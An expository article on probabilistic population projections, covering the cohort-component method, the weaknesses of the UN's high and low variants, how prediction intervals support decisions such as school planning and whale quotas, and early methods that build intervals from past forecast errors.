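# Probabilistic population forecasts: the case for them, how their uncertainty intervals are made, and how the intervals are checked

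## How a population projection is made

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will live in a place at future dates, usually by age and sex, given assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Governments use projections for planning, and climate scientists use them to forecast warming. The best-known set comes from the Population Division of the United Nations (UN), which has published projections since 1951 and now covers 237 countries and areas up to 2100. As of September 2026, the latest edition is the twenty-eighth, *World Population Prospects 2024*.

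For decades the UN published point projections of population, which gave one figure per country and year with no statement of its likely error. It also published a high and a low alternative to each figure, again without probabilities. The UN now publishes probabilities as well, but the arithmetic underlying the projections is much older and simple enough to do by hand.

### Three summary rates

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the average number of children a woman would have if she lived through the current birth rates at every age. To compute it, a demographer adds up the yearly birth rates for each age group of women and multiplies the sum by the width of the groups in years. If the rates in the seven five-year groups from 15 to 49 add up to 0.42 births per woman, the TFR is 5 × 0.42 = 2.1. The United Nations puts the world's TFR at 2.25 in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate is below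 0.75 in South Korea and four or more in Chad and Niger.

Life expectancy at birth is the equivalent measure for deaths. It is the average number of years newborns would live if current death rates at every age stayed the same throughout their lives. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2024 it had risen to 73.3. The fall reflects the high death rates of the pandemic, so it doesn't imply that babies born in 2021 will live almost two years less than those born in 2019.

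Net migration is immigrants minus emigrants, expressed as a count or per thousand inhabitants. It can be zero even when many people move, as in a country with half a million immigrants and half a million emigrants in a year. The counts for all countries must sum to zero, and the UN constrains its projections so that they do.

### Births plus survivors plus migrants

Next year's population is this year's plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration. Demographers call this the balancing equation. It is true by definition, but it is not much use for projecting a total directly, because births depend on how many women are in their twenties and thirties, and deaths depend on how many people are old. Demographers therefore track each age group separately. In the cohort-component method, they move all the groups forward in time together, subtract deaths, add net migrants, and add newborns as the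 youngest group.

Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, write a simplified version for women only as one line:

n(t+1) = P(t) n(t) + m(t)

Here n(t) lists the number of females in each age group at time t, and m(t) lists the net migrants by age group. P(t), the projection matrix, is a table of rates. Its top row gives, for each age group, the average number of daughters a woman bears during the step who are still alive at its end. The entries just below the diagonal are the survival ratios, the share of each group still alive one step later. This form comes from a 1945 paper by Patrick Leslie, and many textbooks call P(t) the Leslie matrix.

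Take a made-up country with three groups of women, aged 0–24, 25–49 and 50–74, and steps of 25 years. At the start they number 100, 90 and 80 thousand. Only the middle group has children, and each woman in it has 0.9 surviving daughters. Of the youngest group 98 per cent reach the middle one, 95 per cent of the middle group reach the oldest, and nobody lives past 75. Leave migration out for now. One step is then:

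```
| 0     0.9   0 |   | 100 |   | 81.0 |
| 0.98  0     0 | × |  90 | = | 98.0 |
| 0     0.95  0 |   |  80 |   | 85.5 |
```

The 81 thousand girls are 0.9 × 90. The new middle group is 0.98 × 100 = 98 thousand, and the new oldest group is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 thousand. The 80 thousand women who were in the oldest group have all died. The total falls from 270 thousand to 264.5 thousand. The next step repeats the multiplication, starting from the new list.

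Now change one number. Give each woman in the middle group 1.0 surviving daughters, and leave everything else alone.

| Thousands of women (aged 0–24 / 25–49 / 50–74) | 0.9 daughters | Total | 1.0 daughters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 / 90 / 80 | 270.0 | 100 / 90 / 80 | 270.0 |
| After 25 years | 81.0 / 98.0 / 85.5 | 264.5 | 90.0 / 98.0 / 85.5 | 273.5 |
| After 50 years | 88.2 / 79.4 / 93.1 | 260.7 | 98.0 / 88.2 / 93.1 | 279.3 |
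| After 75 years | 71.4 / 86.4 / 75.4 | 233.3 | 88.2 / 96.0 / 83.8 | 268.0 |

(Entries are rounded, so they may not add exactly.)

The arithmetic in both columns is correct, yet the two totals are 9 thousand apart after one step, 18.6 thousand after two and 34.7 thousand after three. The gap grows faster because the extra girls born in the first step are mothers by the third, so there are more mothers and each has more daughters. The change of a tenth of a daughter is small, equal to about a fifth of a child, since about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls.

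The oldest group is the same in both runs for the first 50 years, because a change in fertility affects an age group only when the children born after the change reach that age.

Even in the second run, the population eventually shrinks, because two per cent of girls die before the childbearing ages and each generation of newborns is therefore 0.98 times the size of the one before it. To replace themselves, the women would need 1/0.98, or about 1.02, daughters each. Counting sons, that is about 2.1 children each, which demographers call replacement level. But the total population in this run first rises for 50 years, because large young groups replace smaller old ones as they age. This is called population momentum, and the UN attributes to it 79 per cent of the world's projected growth up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people.

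The projection adds net migration, m(t), to each group. If 3 thousand more women of the middle group arrive than leave during the first step, m(t) is (0, 3, 0) and the middle group becomes 101 instead of 98. One step later, the migrants have also added 2.7 thousand daughters.

### What the real calculation needs

The UN does the same calculation for both sexes, in single years of age from 0 to 130, one calendar year at a time. The TFR and life expectancy don't give rates for each age, so the UN's demographers first convert them into birth rates for mothers of each age and death rates for each age and sex.

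The first list, the jump-off population, is itself an estimate. The United Nations Population Division describes its method in the methodology report for *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Its analysts start from a population for January 1950 and draft yearly series of fertility, mortality and migration. They run the cohort-component calculation forward to the next census and compare the result with the count, age by age. Where the two differ, they adjust the rates, sometimes the census figures, and occasionally the 1950 population, then run the calculation again. For the 2024 edition, they used 1,910 censuses and 3,189 sample surveys. In a country with few or old censuses, the jump-off population can be somewhat inaccurate before any forecasting begins.

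After that, the projection depends on the future rates. The Population Division notes in the same report that the cohort-component method is not a complete projection method, because it requires projections of fertility, mortality and migration beforehand. Raftery and colleagues write that specifying those rates "is the hard part" and that most of the uncertainty about future population comes from them.

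### Medium, high and low

Raftery and colleagues describe how the UN chose future rates for its 2008 edition. For most countries, an analyst picked one of three preset patterns of fertility decline and one of five preset patterns of gains in life expectancy. Once a country's TFR had fallen to 1.85, the UN held it there. If the TFR was already lower, the UN raised it by 0.05 children every five years until it reached 1.85. These assumptions produced the medium variant. The UN made the high variant by adding half a child to the TFR in every future period, and the low variant by subtracting half a child.

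Statistical models have since replaced the analyst's choice from a short list. In the 2024 edition, the medium scenario uses the average fertility and mortality, and the median net migration, of several thousand simulated futures. The UN still makes the high and low scenarios by adding or subtracting half a child per woman, but it now phases in the difference. Fertility in the high scenario is above the medium by 0.25 births per woman in 2024–2028, 0.4 in 2029–2033 and 0.5 from 2034 on, and fertility in the low scenario is below it by the same amounts. All three scenarios use the same mortality and migration. The fertility adjustments are the same for every country, whether women there have four children or fewer than one.

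Raising or lowering fertility by half a child per woman everywhere for the rest of the century greatly changes the projected population. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives the UN's world totals for 2100 as 6.99 billion people in the low variant, 10.18 billion in the medium and 14.40 billion in the high, which is about twice the low. None of the three has a probability attached, so the low and high variants are poor guides to how far off the medium one might be.

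Variants answer "what if" questions well. The 2024 edition has thirteen deterministic scenarios, including one without migration and one in which fertility moves immediately to replacement level. By comparing them, the UN can separate the causes of growth. It estimates momentum using a scenario with replacement fertility, constant mortality and no migration, so any remaining growth must come from the age structure.

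### Predictive distributions and prediction intervals

To show how likely different outcomes are, a forecast needs a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the values that a future quantity could take. Published tables usually give only a few of its percentiles. The outcome has a 10 per cent chance of falling below the 10th percentile, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the 50th, which is the median, and a 90 per cent chance of falling below the 90th.

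A prediction interval is a range that, according to the forecast, will contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual 80 per cent interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and the 95 per cent interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. The UN simulates 2,000 trajectories, or paths through all the future years, for each country. Its 95 per cent interval for the population in a given year is roughly the range left after removing the 50 lowest and 50 highest results.

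The medium scenario is easy to confuse with the median. The medium scenario is a single cohort-component run on central values of the three inputs, and the median is the middle value of the simulated results. The two are usually close.

In 2024, about 85 million people aged 80 or over lived in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, among them China, Germany, Japan and Russia. The United Nations projects around 267 million for 2100, with a 95 per cent interval of 203 to 358 million, meaning that its models give a 95 per cent chance that the number will lie in that range. If the interval is the usual central one, with equal chances of the number falling above or below it, the chance of more than 358 million is about 1 in 40. The interval reaches 64 million below the central figure and 91 million above it, so a single "plus or minus" figure would misdescribe it.

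Everyone who will be 80 or over in 2100 was born by 2020, so the future birth rate does not affect the size of this group, just as it did not affect the oldest group in the first 50 years of the worked example. The whole spread of 155 million comes from uncertainty about how long people now alive will live, with some contribution from migration. The high and low variants change only births from 2024 on, so they show none of this spread.

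Births do matter for total population, and its intervals widen further into the future. In a brief on its 2019 projections, which the 2024 edition has replaced, the United Nations (2019) gave 95 per cent intervals for world population of 8.5 to 8.6 billion in 2030, 9.4 to 10.1 billion in 2050 and 9.4 to 12.7 billion in 2100. The first two intervals are narrow partly because more than half of the people who will be alive in 2050 had already been born when the brief came out. By the end of the century, the interval for yearly births ran from 25 per cent below the medium projection to 36 per cent above it, while the interval for deaths was about 5 per cent either way.

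Each of these intervals applies to one quantity in one year. The chance that the population falls inside the 95 per cent intervals for both 2050 and 2100 is less than 95 per cent. The chance that it also stays inside the band in all the years between is lower still, because a trajectory can leave the band and come back.

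## Why a distribution serves users better than a single figure

In 1981 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote that nobody should hold demographers responsible for getting the population wrong 20 years ahead, any more than geologists for failing to predict an earthquake that far ahead. He added that the public could fairly expect a warning of "what the error of our estimates is likely to be". *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) opens a collection of papers with this passage. Raftery and colleagues trace users' calls for a stated range of error in the UN's projections back to 1986, but the UN did not publish its first official probabilities until July 2014.

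The aim of a predictive distribution is only to give users a fuller picture of the uncertainty, as Keilman (2020) notes in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*. It does not make the central figure more accurate, and a forecaster can build it around the old medium variant. So the case for distributions depends on what users can do with the spread that they cannot do with the central figure alone.

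### A range without a probability

Around 2000, Statistics Norway expected between 401,000 and 436,000 children aged 6 to 12 in Norway in 2010. The lower figure assumed 1.5 children per woman and the higher one 2.1. Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2002), in *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, point out that a school planner needs to know whether the chance that the number will fall in this range is 30, 60 or 90 per cent. Building classrooms looks much safer if the chance is 90 per cent, but at 30 per cent the planner should expect surprises and pay for flexibility, perhaps by renting.

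They then made their own probabilistic forecast for Norway up to 2050, centred on the official medium variant, and used it to work out how likely each official range was to contain the true value. For fertility, the chance was 46 per cent in 2010, 31 per cent in 2030 and 24 per cent in 2050. For life expectancy, it rose from just over a third in the first decade to just over 60 per cent in 2050. For total population, it was close to two-thirds throughout. All these ranges appeared in one publication under the same labels, so readers could not tell which were more likely to contain the true value.

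The percentages come from a model, and Keilman and colleagues warn that another model could give quite different ones. They are most confident in their intervals up to 15 or 20 years ahead, where the widths match the errors of old Norwegian forecasts fairly well.

Two planning examples from Keilman and colleagues show how much it can matter that a forecast gives no probabilities. A study of hospital demand had used the official low and high variants to conclude that Norwegians would need between 2.7 and 4.0 million days in hospital in 2050, compared with 1.9 million at the time. Most patients are over 65, and the numbers of very old people are among the hardest to forecast. Keilman and colleagues estimated that the chance of the outcome falling within this range was less than two-thirds, and perhaps less than one-half. In the second example, a simulation of public pensions, the contribution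 rate for 2030 came out between 21 and 25 per cent of earnings, depending on disability and women's employment. Relative to the central value, that range was slightly narrower than the two-thirds prediction interval for the ratio of old people to people of working age, so demographic uncertainty alone was likely to obscure the differences between the policy options under study.

A point projection is enough for some users. Keilman and colleagues think a planner who looks five years ahead can safely use one. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, says the same of people who have little at stake or for whom guessing too high is about as bad as guessing too low. His example is someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt.

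### The defects of high and low variants

High and low variants give users a range, but a forecaster cannot make them an adequate substitute for a distribution just by attaching a probability. The same pair of variants gives ranges of very different reliability for different quantities, countries and years.

In Statistics Norway's forecast for 2050, the number of people aged 67 and over ranged from 911,000 in the low-growth variant to 1,244,000 in the high-growth one. The old-age dependency ratio, which is the number of old people divided by the number of working age, was almost the same in both, at 0.364 and 0.360. In the high-growth variant people live longer and also have more children, so the numbers of old people and workers rise together and the ratio barely changes. Keilman and colleagues simulated futures that can combine long lives with few births, and found a two-thirds interval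 of 0.31 to 0.44 for the ratio.

*The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), by a panel of demographers for the US National Research Council, describes two sets of American forecasts that gave opposite impressions of what was uncertain. The Census Bureau's highest series combined high fertility, low mortality and high immigration. Its projections for 2050 had a range of 26 per cent either side of the middle for the working-age population, 27 per cent for the elderly, and only 3 per cent for the ratio of the two. The actuaries of the Social Security Administration, who care about pension costs, combined high fertility with high mortality instead, which gave a wide range for the ratio and a narrow one for total population. The Census Bureau's ranges therefore made ageing look nearly certain and growth uncertain, while the actuaries' ranges suggested the reverse.

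The UN's high and low variants add or subtract half a child per woman in every country, but fertility is more uncertain in some countries than in others. Alkema, Gerland and colleagues explain in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* that the resulting range is too narrow for countries where women have three or more children and too wide for countries with low fertility. In Burkina Faso, where the fertility rate was about 6 children per woman in 2005–2010, the UN's probabilistic model gave a median of 2.1 for the end of the century, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.5 to 3.0. Half a child either way would give 1.6 to 2.6. The median for total population in 2100 was 75 million, with an 80 per cent interval of 41 to 126 million, much wider than the range between the variants.

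The problem with variants is worse when countries are added together. The UN's high variant for the world assumes that fertility is above the medium in every country at once. Ronald Lee, an American demographer, criticised this assumption in *Probabilistic approaches to population forecasting* (1998). Variants treat the errors for all ages, years and countries as perfectly correlated. Real errors partly cancel, so the world total is far less likely to reach its high variant than a single country is to reach its own. Variants also exclude a baby boom followed by a bust. A range that is right for the long-run average of fertility is too narrow for single years. In the United States, according to the National Research Council, it is only about 60 per cent as wide as single years require.

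Past projections support these logical arguments. The National Research Council panel compared the high and low variants from nine rounds of UN projections with actual populations between 1965 and 1995. The world population fell between the two variants in 70 per cent of cases. It did so about half the time for projections of 5 or 10 years, and nearly always for projections of 15 years or more. The populations of seven individual regions fell between the variants less than 20 per cent of the time at 5 years, and about 40 per cent of the time at 20 years or more.

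The UN's ranges did no better for single countries. Of 212 countries for which the UN made projections in 1995, only about 20 per cent had a 2005 population between the low and high variants. The range was narrow because the variants differed only in fertility. Suppose a country has 20 births a year per thousand inhabitants and a TFR of 2.5. The high variant's extra half a child per woman would add a fifth to its births, or 4 per thousand inhabitants a year. Even if the whole difference applied from the first day, the high variant would be only about 4 per cent above the medium after ten years. That margin also had to cover errors in deaths, migration and the jump-off population. Wrong growth rates seem to have contributed more to the misses than wrong jump-off populations.

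The comparison also led to a simple rule for making better intervals. If N′ is the medium projection for ten years ahead, the interval runs from N′/k to k × N′, where k depends on the size of the country. For the intervals to contain 95 per cent of the 2005 outcomes, k had to be about 1.11 for countries of around a billion people and 1.45 for countries of around 100,000. A country with a projected population of 100,000 would get an interval of roughly 69,000 to 145,000, and one with a billion would get 900 million to 1.11 billion. The rule is easy to apply and reflects the fact that small populations are harder to forecast. But k was fitted to a single decade, so the same values might not contain 95 per cent of outcomes in another, and the rule covers only a ten-year horizon.

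Scientists who study whale populations gave up variants for the same reasons. The International Whaling Commission sets quotas for the Inuit hunt of bowhead whales off Alaska and Siberia. Its scientists used to run a cohort model of the whale stock with high, central and low inputs, and took the span of the results as a rough prediction interval. Raftery, who worked on the problem, recounts that the commission's scientific committee rejected this practice in 1991 because the span had no probability attached and could therefore lead to decisions that were riskier than they seemed. A full distribution replaced it, from which the committee needed only one number.

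### Choosing a percentile when errors have unequal costs

Suppose a city must decide how many first-year school places to provide for the children born in a given year. It forecasts births as a normal distribution with mean 100,000 and standard deviation 10,000. For simplicity, assume that every child stays in the city and needs one place. A spare place costs 1 unit, for the seat and its share of the heating. A missing place costs 3 units, because the city has to rent rooms and hire staff at short notice.

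Start from any plan of q places and consider adding one more. If births turn out at or below q, the extra place stands empty and the city loses 1 unit. If births turn out above q, the place saves 3 units. Write F(q) for the probability that births are at or below q. The extra place is worth having as long as

3 × (1 − F(q)) > 1 × F(q)

and the city should stop adding when the two sides are equal, which happens at F(q) = 3/4. The best plan is the 75th percentile of the distribution. For a normal distribution this is the mean plus 0.674 standard deviations, or about 106,700 places.

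| Plan | Places | Expected spare places | Expected missing places | Expected cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 75th percentile | 106,700 | 8,200 | 1,500 | 12,700 |
| 90th percentile | 112,800 | 13,300 | 500 | 14,700 |

(Figures are rounded to the nearest hundred.)

Planning for the mean costs about 16,000 units on average, and planning for the 75th percentile costs about 12,700, roughly 20 per cent less. Even planning for the 90th percentile, which is too cautious for these costs, is cheaper on average than planning for the mean.

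In general, the best percentile equals the loss from a shortage divided by the sum of the losses from a shortage and a surplus. When the two losses are equal, the best percentile is the 50th, which is the median. Users need to know only the ratio of the losses, not their money values. Raftery, who credits the result to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, thinks this makes the rule practical, since people who cannot write down a full account of their losses may still be able to say that a shortage is about three times as bad as a surplus.

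A point projection of 100,000 births is not enough for the city to work out the right number of places, even if it knows its costs exactly. If the standard deviation were 20,000 instead of 10,000, the best plan would be about 113,500 places, though the mean would be the same. Variants do not help either, because nobody knows which percentiles they correspond to.

Raftery suggests basing school closures on something like the 90th percentile of future enrolment. A town should not close a school unless the chance of needing it again is small, and even when enrolment is projected to fall, there can be a substantial chance that it will hold steady or rise. By the rule above, using the 90th percentile means treating a shortage as nine times as bad as a surplus.

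The whale quota used the other end of the distribution. The scientific committee wanted to know how many whales hunters could take in a year without shrinking the stock. It recommended the 5th percentile of its estimate as the upper limit, so that the risk of taking too many was at most 5 per cent, and the commission set the quota slightly below that. The members did not weigh the value of a whale against the benefit to the Inuit, because they thought they could not agree on it, but they could agree on a 5 per cent risk. Over the next ten years the stock grew substantially and the hunt continued. That is consistent with a cautious quota, but one growing stock can't show whether the 5th percentile was a better choice than the 10th.

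In a third case, a distribution supported a bolder decision. Raftery's own statistics department at the University of Washington had been offering places to too few graduate students, and was losing about four teaching posts a year to students from other departments. In 2010 he computed a distribution of lost posts for each possible number of offers. At twenty offers, the department was as likely to lose posts as to need extra funding. The chair chose 23, which reduced the chance of losing posts to one in three, and the department funded everyone who accepted. Raftery later inferred that the chair had acted as if a lost post were twice as bad as an unfunded student. Nobody had stated that preference at the time, even though the people involved were trained statisticians.

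A distribution also helps users judge whether a surprise is a real change, because it shows how large a deviation to expect, which a point projection alone does not. If the city in the example records 108,000 births, the figure lies inside the 80 per cent interval of about 87,200 to 112,800, and the planners can carry on while watching the next year's figure. If it records 125,000, that is two and a half standard deviations above the mean, and they should find out what has happened. Raftery describes using projections of HIV infection in the same way, since some rises are to be expected and only unusually large ones should prompt a new policy.

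### "What if" projections and conditional forecasts

Some forecasters reply that a projection, unlike a forecast, calculates what would follow if fertility, mortality and migration took certain values, so it can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong.

That defence is sound for a scenario such as constant fertility, which nobody offers as likely, but it is weaker for the medium variant. The National Research Council panel observed that the central scenario had gradually turned from a hypothetical calculation into a forecast, and planners use it as one. Keilman and colleagues add that a long-range plan based on a conditional projection is of limited use unless somebody shows that the demographic uncertainty is negligible. A pension ministry needs to know how likely the assumed trends are to hold, as well as what happens if they do.

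Policy users often want scenarios so that they can compare futures with and without a policy, and a single distribution for the future as a whole does not separate the two. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2003) argues that a probabilistic forecast can also make this comparison. The paper sorts 2,000 simulated futures of the world's population by their average total fertility rate over 2000–2050. A third had an average below 1.6, a third between 1.6 and 1.8, and a third above 1.8. It also splits the futures into three groups by life expectancy, then gives the median and the 80 per cent interval for each combination of fertility and life expectancy.

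| World population in 2050, medium life expectancy | Median | 80 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low fertility (below 1.6) | 7.7 billion | 7.0–8.3 billion |
| High fertility (above 1.8) | 10.0 billion | 9.0–10.9 billion |

The median for all futures together was 8.8 billion. The forecast is more than 20 years old and its levels are out of date, but the comparison still shows how the method helps users. The medians for low and high fertility differ by 2.3 billion people, while those for low and high life expectancy, with fertility in its middle group, differ by only 0.9 billion. The two fertility intervals also do not overlap, which a pair of deterministic scenarios could not show.

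Sanderson and colleagues selected futures in which fertility happened to be low, which are not quite the same as futures in which a government lowered it. Their model assumes that deviations in fertility and mortality are independent within a region. Estimating the effects of a policy that changed both, as better schooling might, would therefore require a model that links them.

They also used the simulated futures to study whether to act now or wait, a question that scenarios can't address. A government might raise taxes today for a retirement fund, or wait ten years for a better view of how fast its population is ageing. To see how much it would learn by waiting, one can sort the simulated futures by what happened in the first ten years, for instance by whether the population ended the decade above or below its median, and compare the two groups' forecasts for 2050. If the forecasts are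 nearly the same, the government would learn little about the population by waiting. Sanderson and colleagues suggest climate policy as another use, since future emissions depend partly on how many people there will be.

### Probabilities for human choices

The objection that sounds most damaging is about precision. The demographer Nicholas Eberstadt raised it in 2014, when *Science* published the UN's new method. He said that global fertility is "a matter of human volition", that no statistical model can overcome that, and that experts have trouble explaining past fertility, let alone anticipating it. His remarks appear in C-Fam's *Population Projections Prompt Predictable Panic, Pundits Push Problematic Policies*, a news item from an advocacy group that opposes the UN's family planning work. Lutz and Goldstein report an earlier, related complaint by the Belgian demographer Ron Lesthaeghe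 that probabilistic forecasts were "too mechanistic" and ignored most of what scientists know about why people have children, move or die.

Eberstadt is right that people choose, but his point counts against every forecast of births, and most of all against a point projection, which assigns one exact value to the outcome of billions of choices. If fertility is hard to foresee, the natural response is to publish a wide interval. Without any interval, users have to guess how uncertain the forecast is. Lesthaeghe's complaint applies more to methods that only extend past series than to those in which experts argue about future trends, as Lutz and Goldstein note.

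The rest of the objection is serious, because an interval labelled "80 per cent" may not have an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. Keilman gives two examples for France. One forecast, with a jump-off year of 2003, had an 80 per cent interval for 2050 of 56.5 to 82.2 million people, a width of 25.7 million. Another, by Costemalle, had an 80 per cent interval for 2070 of 68.1 to 75.0 million, a width of 6.9 million. Both looked about 46 years ahead, yet the first interval is nearly four times as wide as the second, so it is hard to believe that both sets of forecasters judged their uncertainty correctly. Lutz and Goldstein recommend telling users that such ranges are indicative and depend on the model, and are not precise, objective probabilities. That is honest advice, but checking the intervals against outcomes would be better still.

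A distribution can be useful without being exactly right. In the school places example, suppose the forecasters stated a standard deviation of 10,000 when the true one was 20,000. The city's plan of 106,700 places would be too low, but its expected cost would still be about 15 per cent below that of planning for the mean. If the true standard deviation were 5,000, the plan would be too high but still about 5 per cent cheaper than planning for the mean. An error of a factor of two in either direction loses part of the benefit, but the distribution is still a better guide than the point projection, at least with these costs and a correct mean.

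Beyond some horizon, the distribution may be so wide that the forecast is of little use, which is itself useful to know. Keilman and colleagues concluded that their interval for Norwegians under 20 in 2030 was too wide to be very informative. Some demographers would stop all forecasts at about 30 years, but the National Research Council panel preferred to show the uncertainty and let users decide when a forecast is no longer useful.

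### What users make of intervals

Lutz and Goldstein report a practical doubt, that most users ignore even the high and low variants and would be even less likely to use a full distribution. They answer that users may ignore the variants because nobody can say what the variants represent.

*Subnational population forecasts* (Wilson and Shalley, 2019) reports a survey of 82 people who used population forecasts in Australia, most of them in government, and focus groups with 19. Of the 67 who answered the main question, 60 wanted information about uncertainty. About half of those who already took account of uncertainty consulted high and low variants, and the focus groups confirmed that people read these as if they were prediction intervals. Only about 10 per cent used actual intervals or error bounds. When tested, 63 per cent understood what an 80 per cent interval means.

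Wilson and Shalley acknowledge that the survey probably drew people interested in uncertainty, because it recruited volunteers through professional networks. The 90 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates demand among users in general, and the 63 per cent figure probably overestimates their understanding.

They also asked which figure people would use for an investment of 1 million Australian dollars that depended on the population 30 years ahead, and then for one of 1 billion. For the smaller sum, 16 per cent chose the central projection and 21 per cent the 95 per cent range. For the larger sum, the shares were 22 and 38 per cent. Wilson and Shalley take the shift towards the wider range as a sign of intelligent use. That seems generous, because if the costs of building too much and too little both grow a thousandfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the best percentile.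 One respondent saw this and wrote that the amount invested should not matter once the contingency was settled. Another explained the wider range with "More money, so reduce uncertainty", but choosing a wider interval doesn't reduce uncertainty. A large project may well justify more caution if a failure would be ruinous or hard to reverse, but the size of the sum alone doesn't justify it. The answers suggest that users readily accept intervals but are less sure how to use them. One participant asked how to translate a bound into a plan, and explained that people stick to the middle because nobody can then accuse them of investing too much or too little.

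Research on weather forecasts is more encouraging. Raftery summarises experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues, in which ordinary people made better decisions with calibrated probabilities than without them, and trusted the forecast more. Wording made a large difference. People deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when given the probability of winds *above* 20 knots, but many more when given the equivalent probability of winds below it. When costs and benefits were both in money, people with probabilities came closer to the best decision, though they did not reach it. People followed advice based on the optimal calculation only if they had also seen the probabilities. These results may not carry over fully to population forecasts, because a planner using a 30-year forecast cannot learn within a season whether the forecaster is reliable, as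 someone who checks the weather every day can.

One participant in Wilson and Shalley's focus groups said that government demographers had considered probabilistic projections but dropped them because users "just wanted one number". Raftery plausibly suggests this is because decision-makers who receive a single figure can blame the forecaster if things go wrong, whereas with a range they are responsible themselves.

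The whale quota suggests how to serve such users. Once the scientific committee had settled on the 5th percentile, the politicians discussed that number and largely ignored the rest of the distribution. This was no harder for them than using a single best guess. A population office could likewise give a school planner one figure, such as the 75th percentile, if the planner first stated how the costs of overestimating and underestimating compare. Some of Wilson and Shalley's respondents feared that each government department would then pick the number that suited it. That is a risk, but departments with different costs should plan on different percentiles, and if they all use one published distribution, anyone can see which percentile each has chosen and ask why.

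### Which statistical offices publish distributions

Few statistical offices have switched to probabilistic forecasts. In 2020 Keilman knew of three national offices that had: Statistics Netherlands, which pioneered the practice in the late 1990s; Statistics New Zealand; and Italy's Istat, which followed in 2018. He also mentioned the UN Population Division. Most agencies still published deterministic projections. France's official 2016 forecast, for example, gave a range of 66.1 to 87.6 million people for 2070 but attached no probability to it. In 2014 Raftery listed the US Census Bureau and the UK's Office for National Statistics among the offices that relied on expert assumptions about future rates.

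Adoption has not been steady. In 2004 Lutz and Goldstein listed Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria among the countries whose agencies had published fully probabilistic forecasts, and said the United States was planning to. Of these, only the Netherlands is on Keilman's list. Statistics Norway's July 2022 projections were deterministic, with high, medium and low assumptions, although an advisory committee of the Norwegian finance ministry had proposed a probabilistic forecast.

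New Zealand is the best-documented case of a national office switching to probabilistic projections. Stats NZ tried them because alternative scenarios indicate possible uncertainty but do not quantify it, as it explained in *Experimental stochastic population projections for New Zealand* (2011). It changed its official method the next year. In *Demographic Projections*, Dunstan and Ball (2016) reviewed the experience of both the office and the New Zealand Treasury, a major user, and found the change less difficult than one might expect. An office can start with simple models of the uncertainty in each input and convert one set of projections at a time.

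Others see higher barriers. According to an article published by the Australian research centre CEPAR, probabilistic forecasts need a lot of data and are complex to produce. Wilson and Shalley suspect that some offices also fear looking incompetent if they publish wide intervals. Users can add up age groups in an ordinary projection to get the total they need, but they cannot add up the ends of intervals, because the errors for different groups partly cancel. In the Norwegian forecast, the 95 per cent interval for total population in 2050 was 3.20 to 7.29 million. Adding the bounds for each age group and sex gave 2.77 to 8.00 million, which is too wide. An office therefore has to publish its simulated futures in a database, or compute the interval for every group that a user might want.

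Offices that cannot manage the full method have simpler options. Goldstein, in *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, showed that under certain assumptions a forecaster can calibrate a few scenarios to approximate the intervals of a full simulation. The CEPAR article proposes giving forecasts a "shelf life", like food. Wilson and Shalley showed their focus groups a version defined as the number of years for which 80 per cent of past errors, in areas of similar size, had stayed within 10 per cent. The participants liked it. A shelf life gives users much less than a distribution, since it contains no percentile to plan on, but it does give the warning that Keyfitz asked for.

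Prediction intervals are most needed for local forecasts, but most work on them, including the UN's, concerns whole countries. In Australia the median error of local forecasts after ten years was 5.4 per cent, and 13.3 per cent for areas with fewer than 1,000 people. Governments plan schools, sewers and care homes at the local level, and government respondents to *A survey of Australian demographic projection users* gave priority to local figures and to horizons of 10 to 19 years.

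## Intervals from past errors, time series and expert judgement

The 75th percentile that a planner uses depends on how wide the forecaster made the distribution. Before the UN adopted its present models, forecasters based this width on the errors of past forecasts, the statistical variation in past birth and death rates, or expert judgement.

### The errors of old forecasts

Many old forecasts were for years that have since passed, so anyone can measure how far they missed. The past-error method assumes that new forecasts will miss by similar amounts. Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, wanted to compare a five-year forecast for Polynesia with a 20-year forecast for Europe, so he measured errors in growth rates instead of populations. Write F(0) and F(T) for the forecaster's jump-off population and the forecast T years later, and P(0) and P(T) for the true figures.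 The error, in percentage points a year, is

Δr = (100 / T) × [ln(F(T) / F(0)) − ln(P(T) / P(0))]

The first logarithm is the growth the forecaster expected, and the second is the growth that occurred. Each is measured from its own jump-off population, so a mistake in that population does not count as an error.

Stoto computed Δr for 21 US Census Bureau forecasts with jump-off years from 1945 to 1970. Nearly all the variation was between jump-off years. The 1945 forecasts were too low by about 0.96 points a year, because the forecasters did not foresee the baby boom. The forecasts from 1955 onwards were too high, because they assumed the boom would last. Stoto therefore split each error into a part shared by all forecasts with the same jump-off year and a remainder. The two parts had standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.13, which combine to √(0.50² + 0.13²) = 0.52. But the 0.50 was estimated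 from only a handful of jump-off years. Using UN forecasts for developed regions, which provided more data, he got a combined figure of 0.28. He settled on 0.3, which he called optimistic.

The central forecast of the United States population in 2000, made from 1975, was about 260 million. An error of 0.3 percentage points in the annual growth rate adds up to 0.075 on the logarithmic scale over 25 years, so the two-thirds interval runs from 260 ÷ e^0.075 to 260 × e^0.075, or 241 to 280 million. Doubling the exponent gives a 95 per cent interval of 224 to 302 million. The 2000 census counted 281 million people, just outside the narrower interval and well inside the wider one. If Stoto had used 0.5 instead of 0.3, both intervals would have been about 1.7 times as wide.

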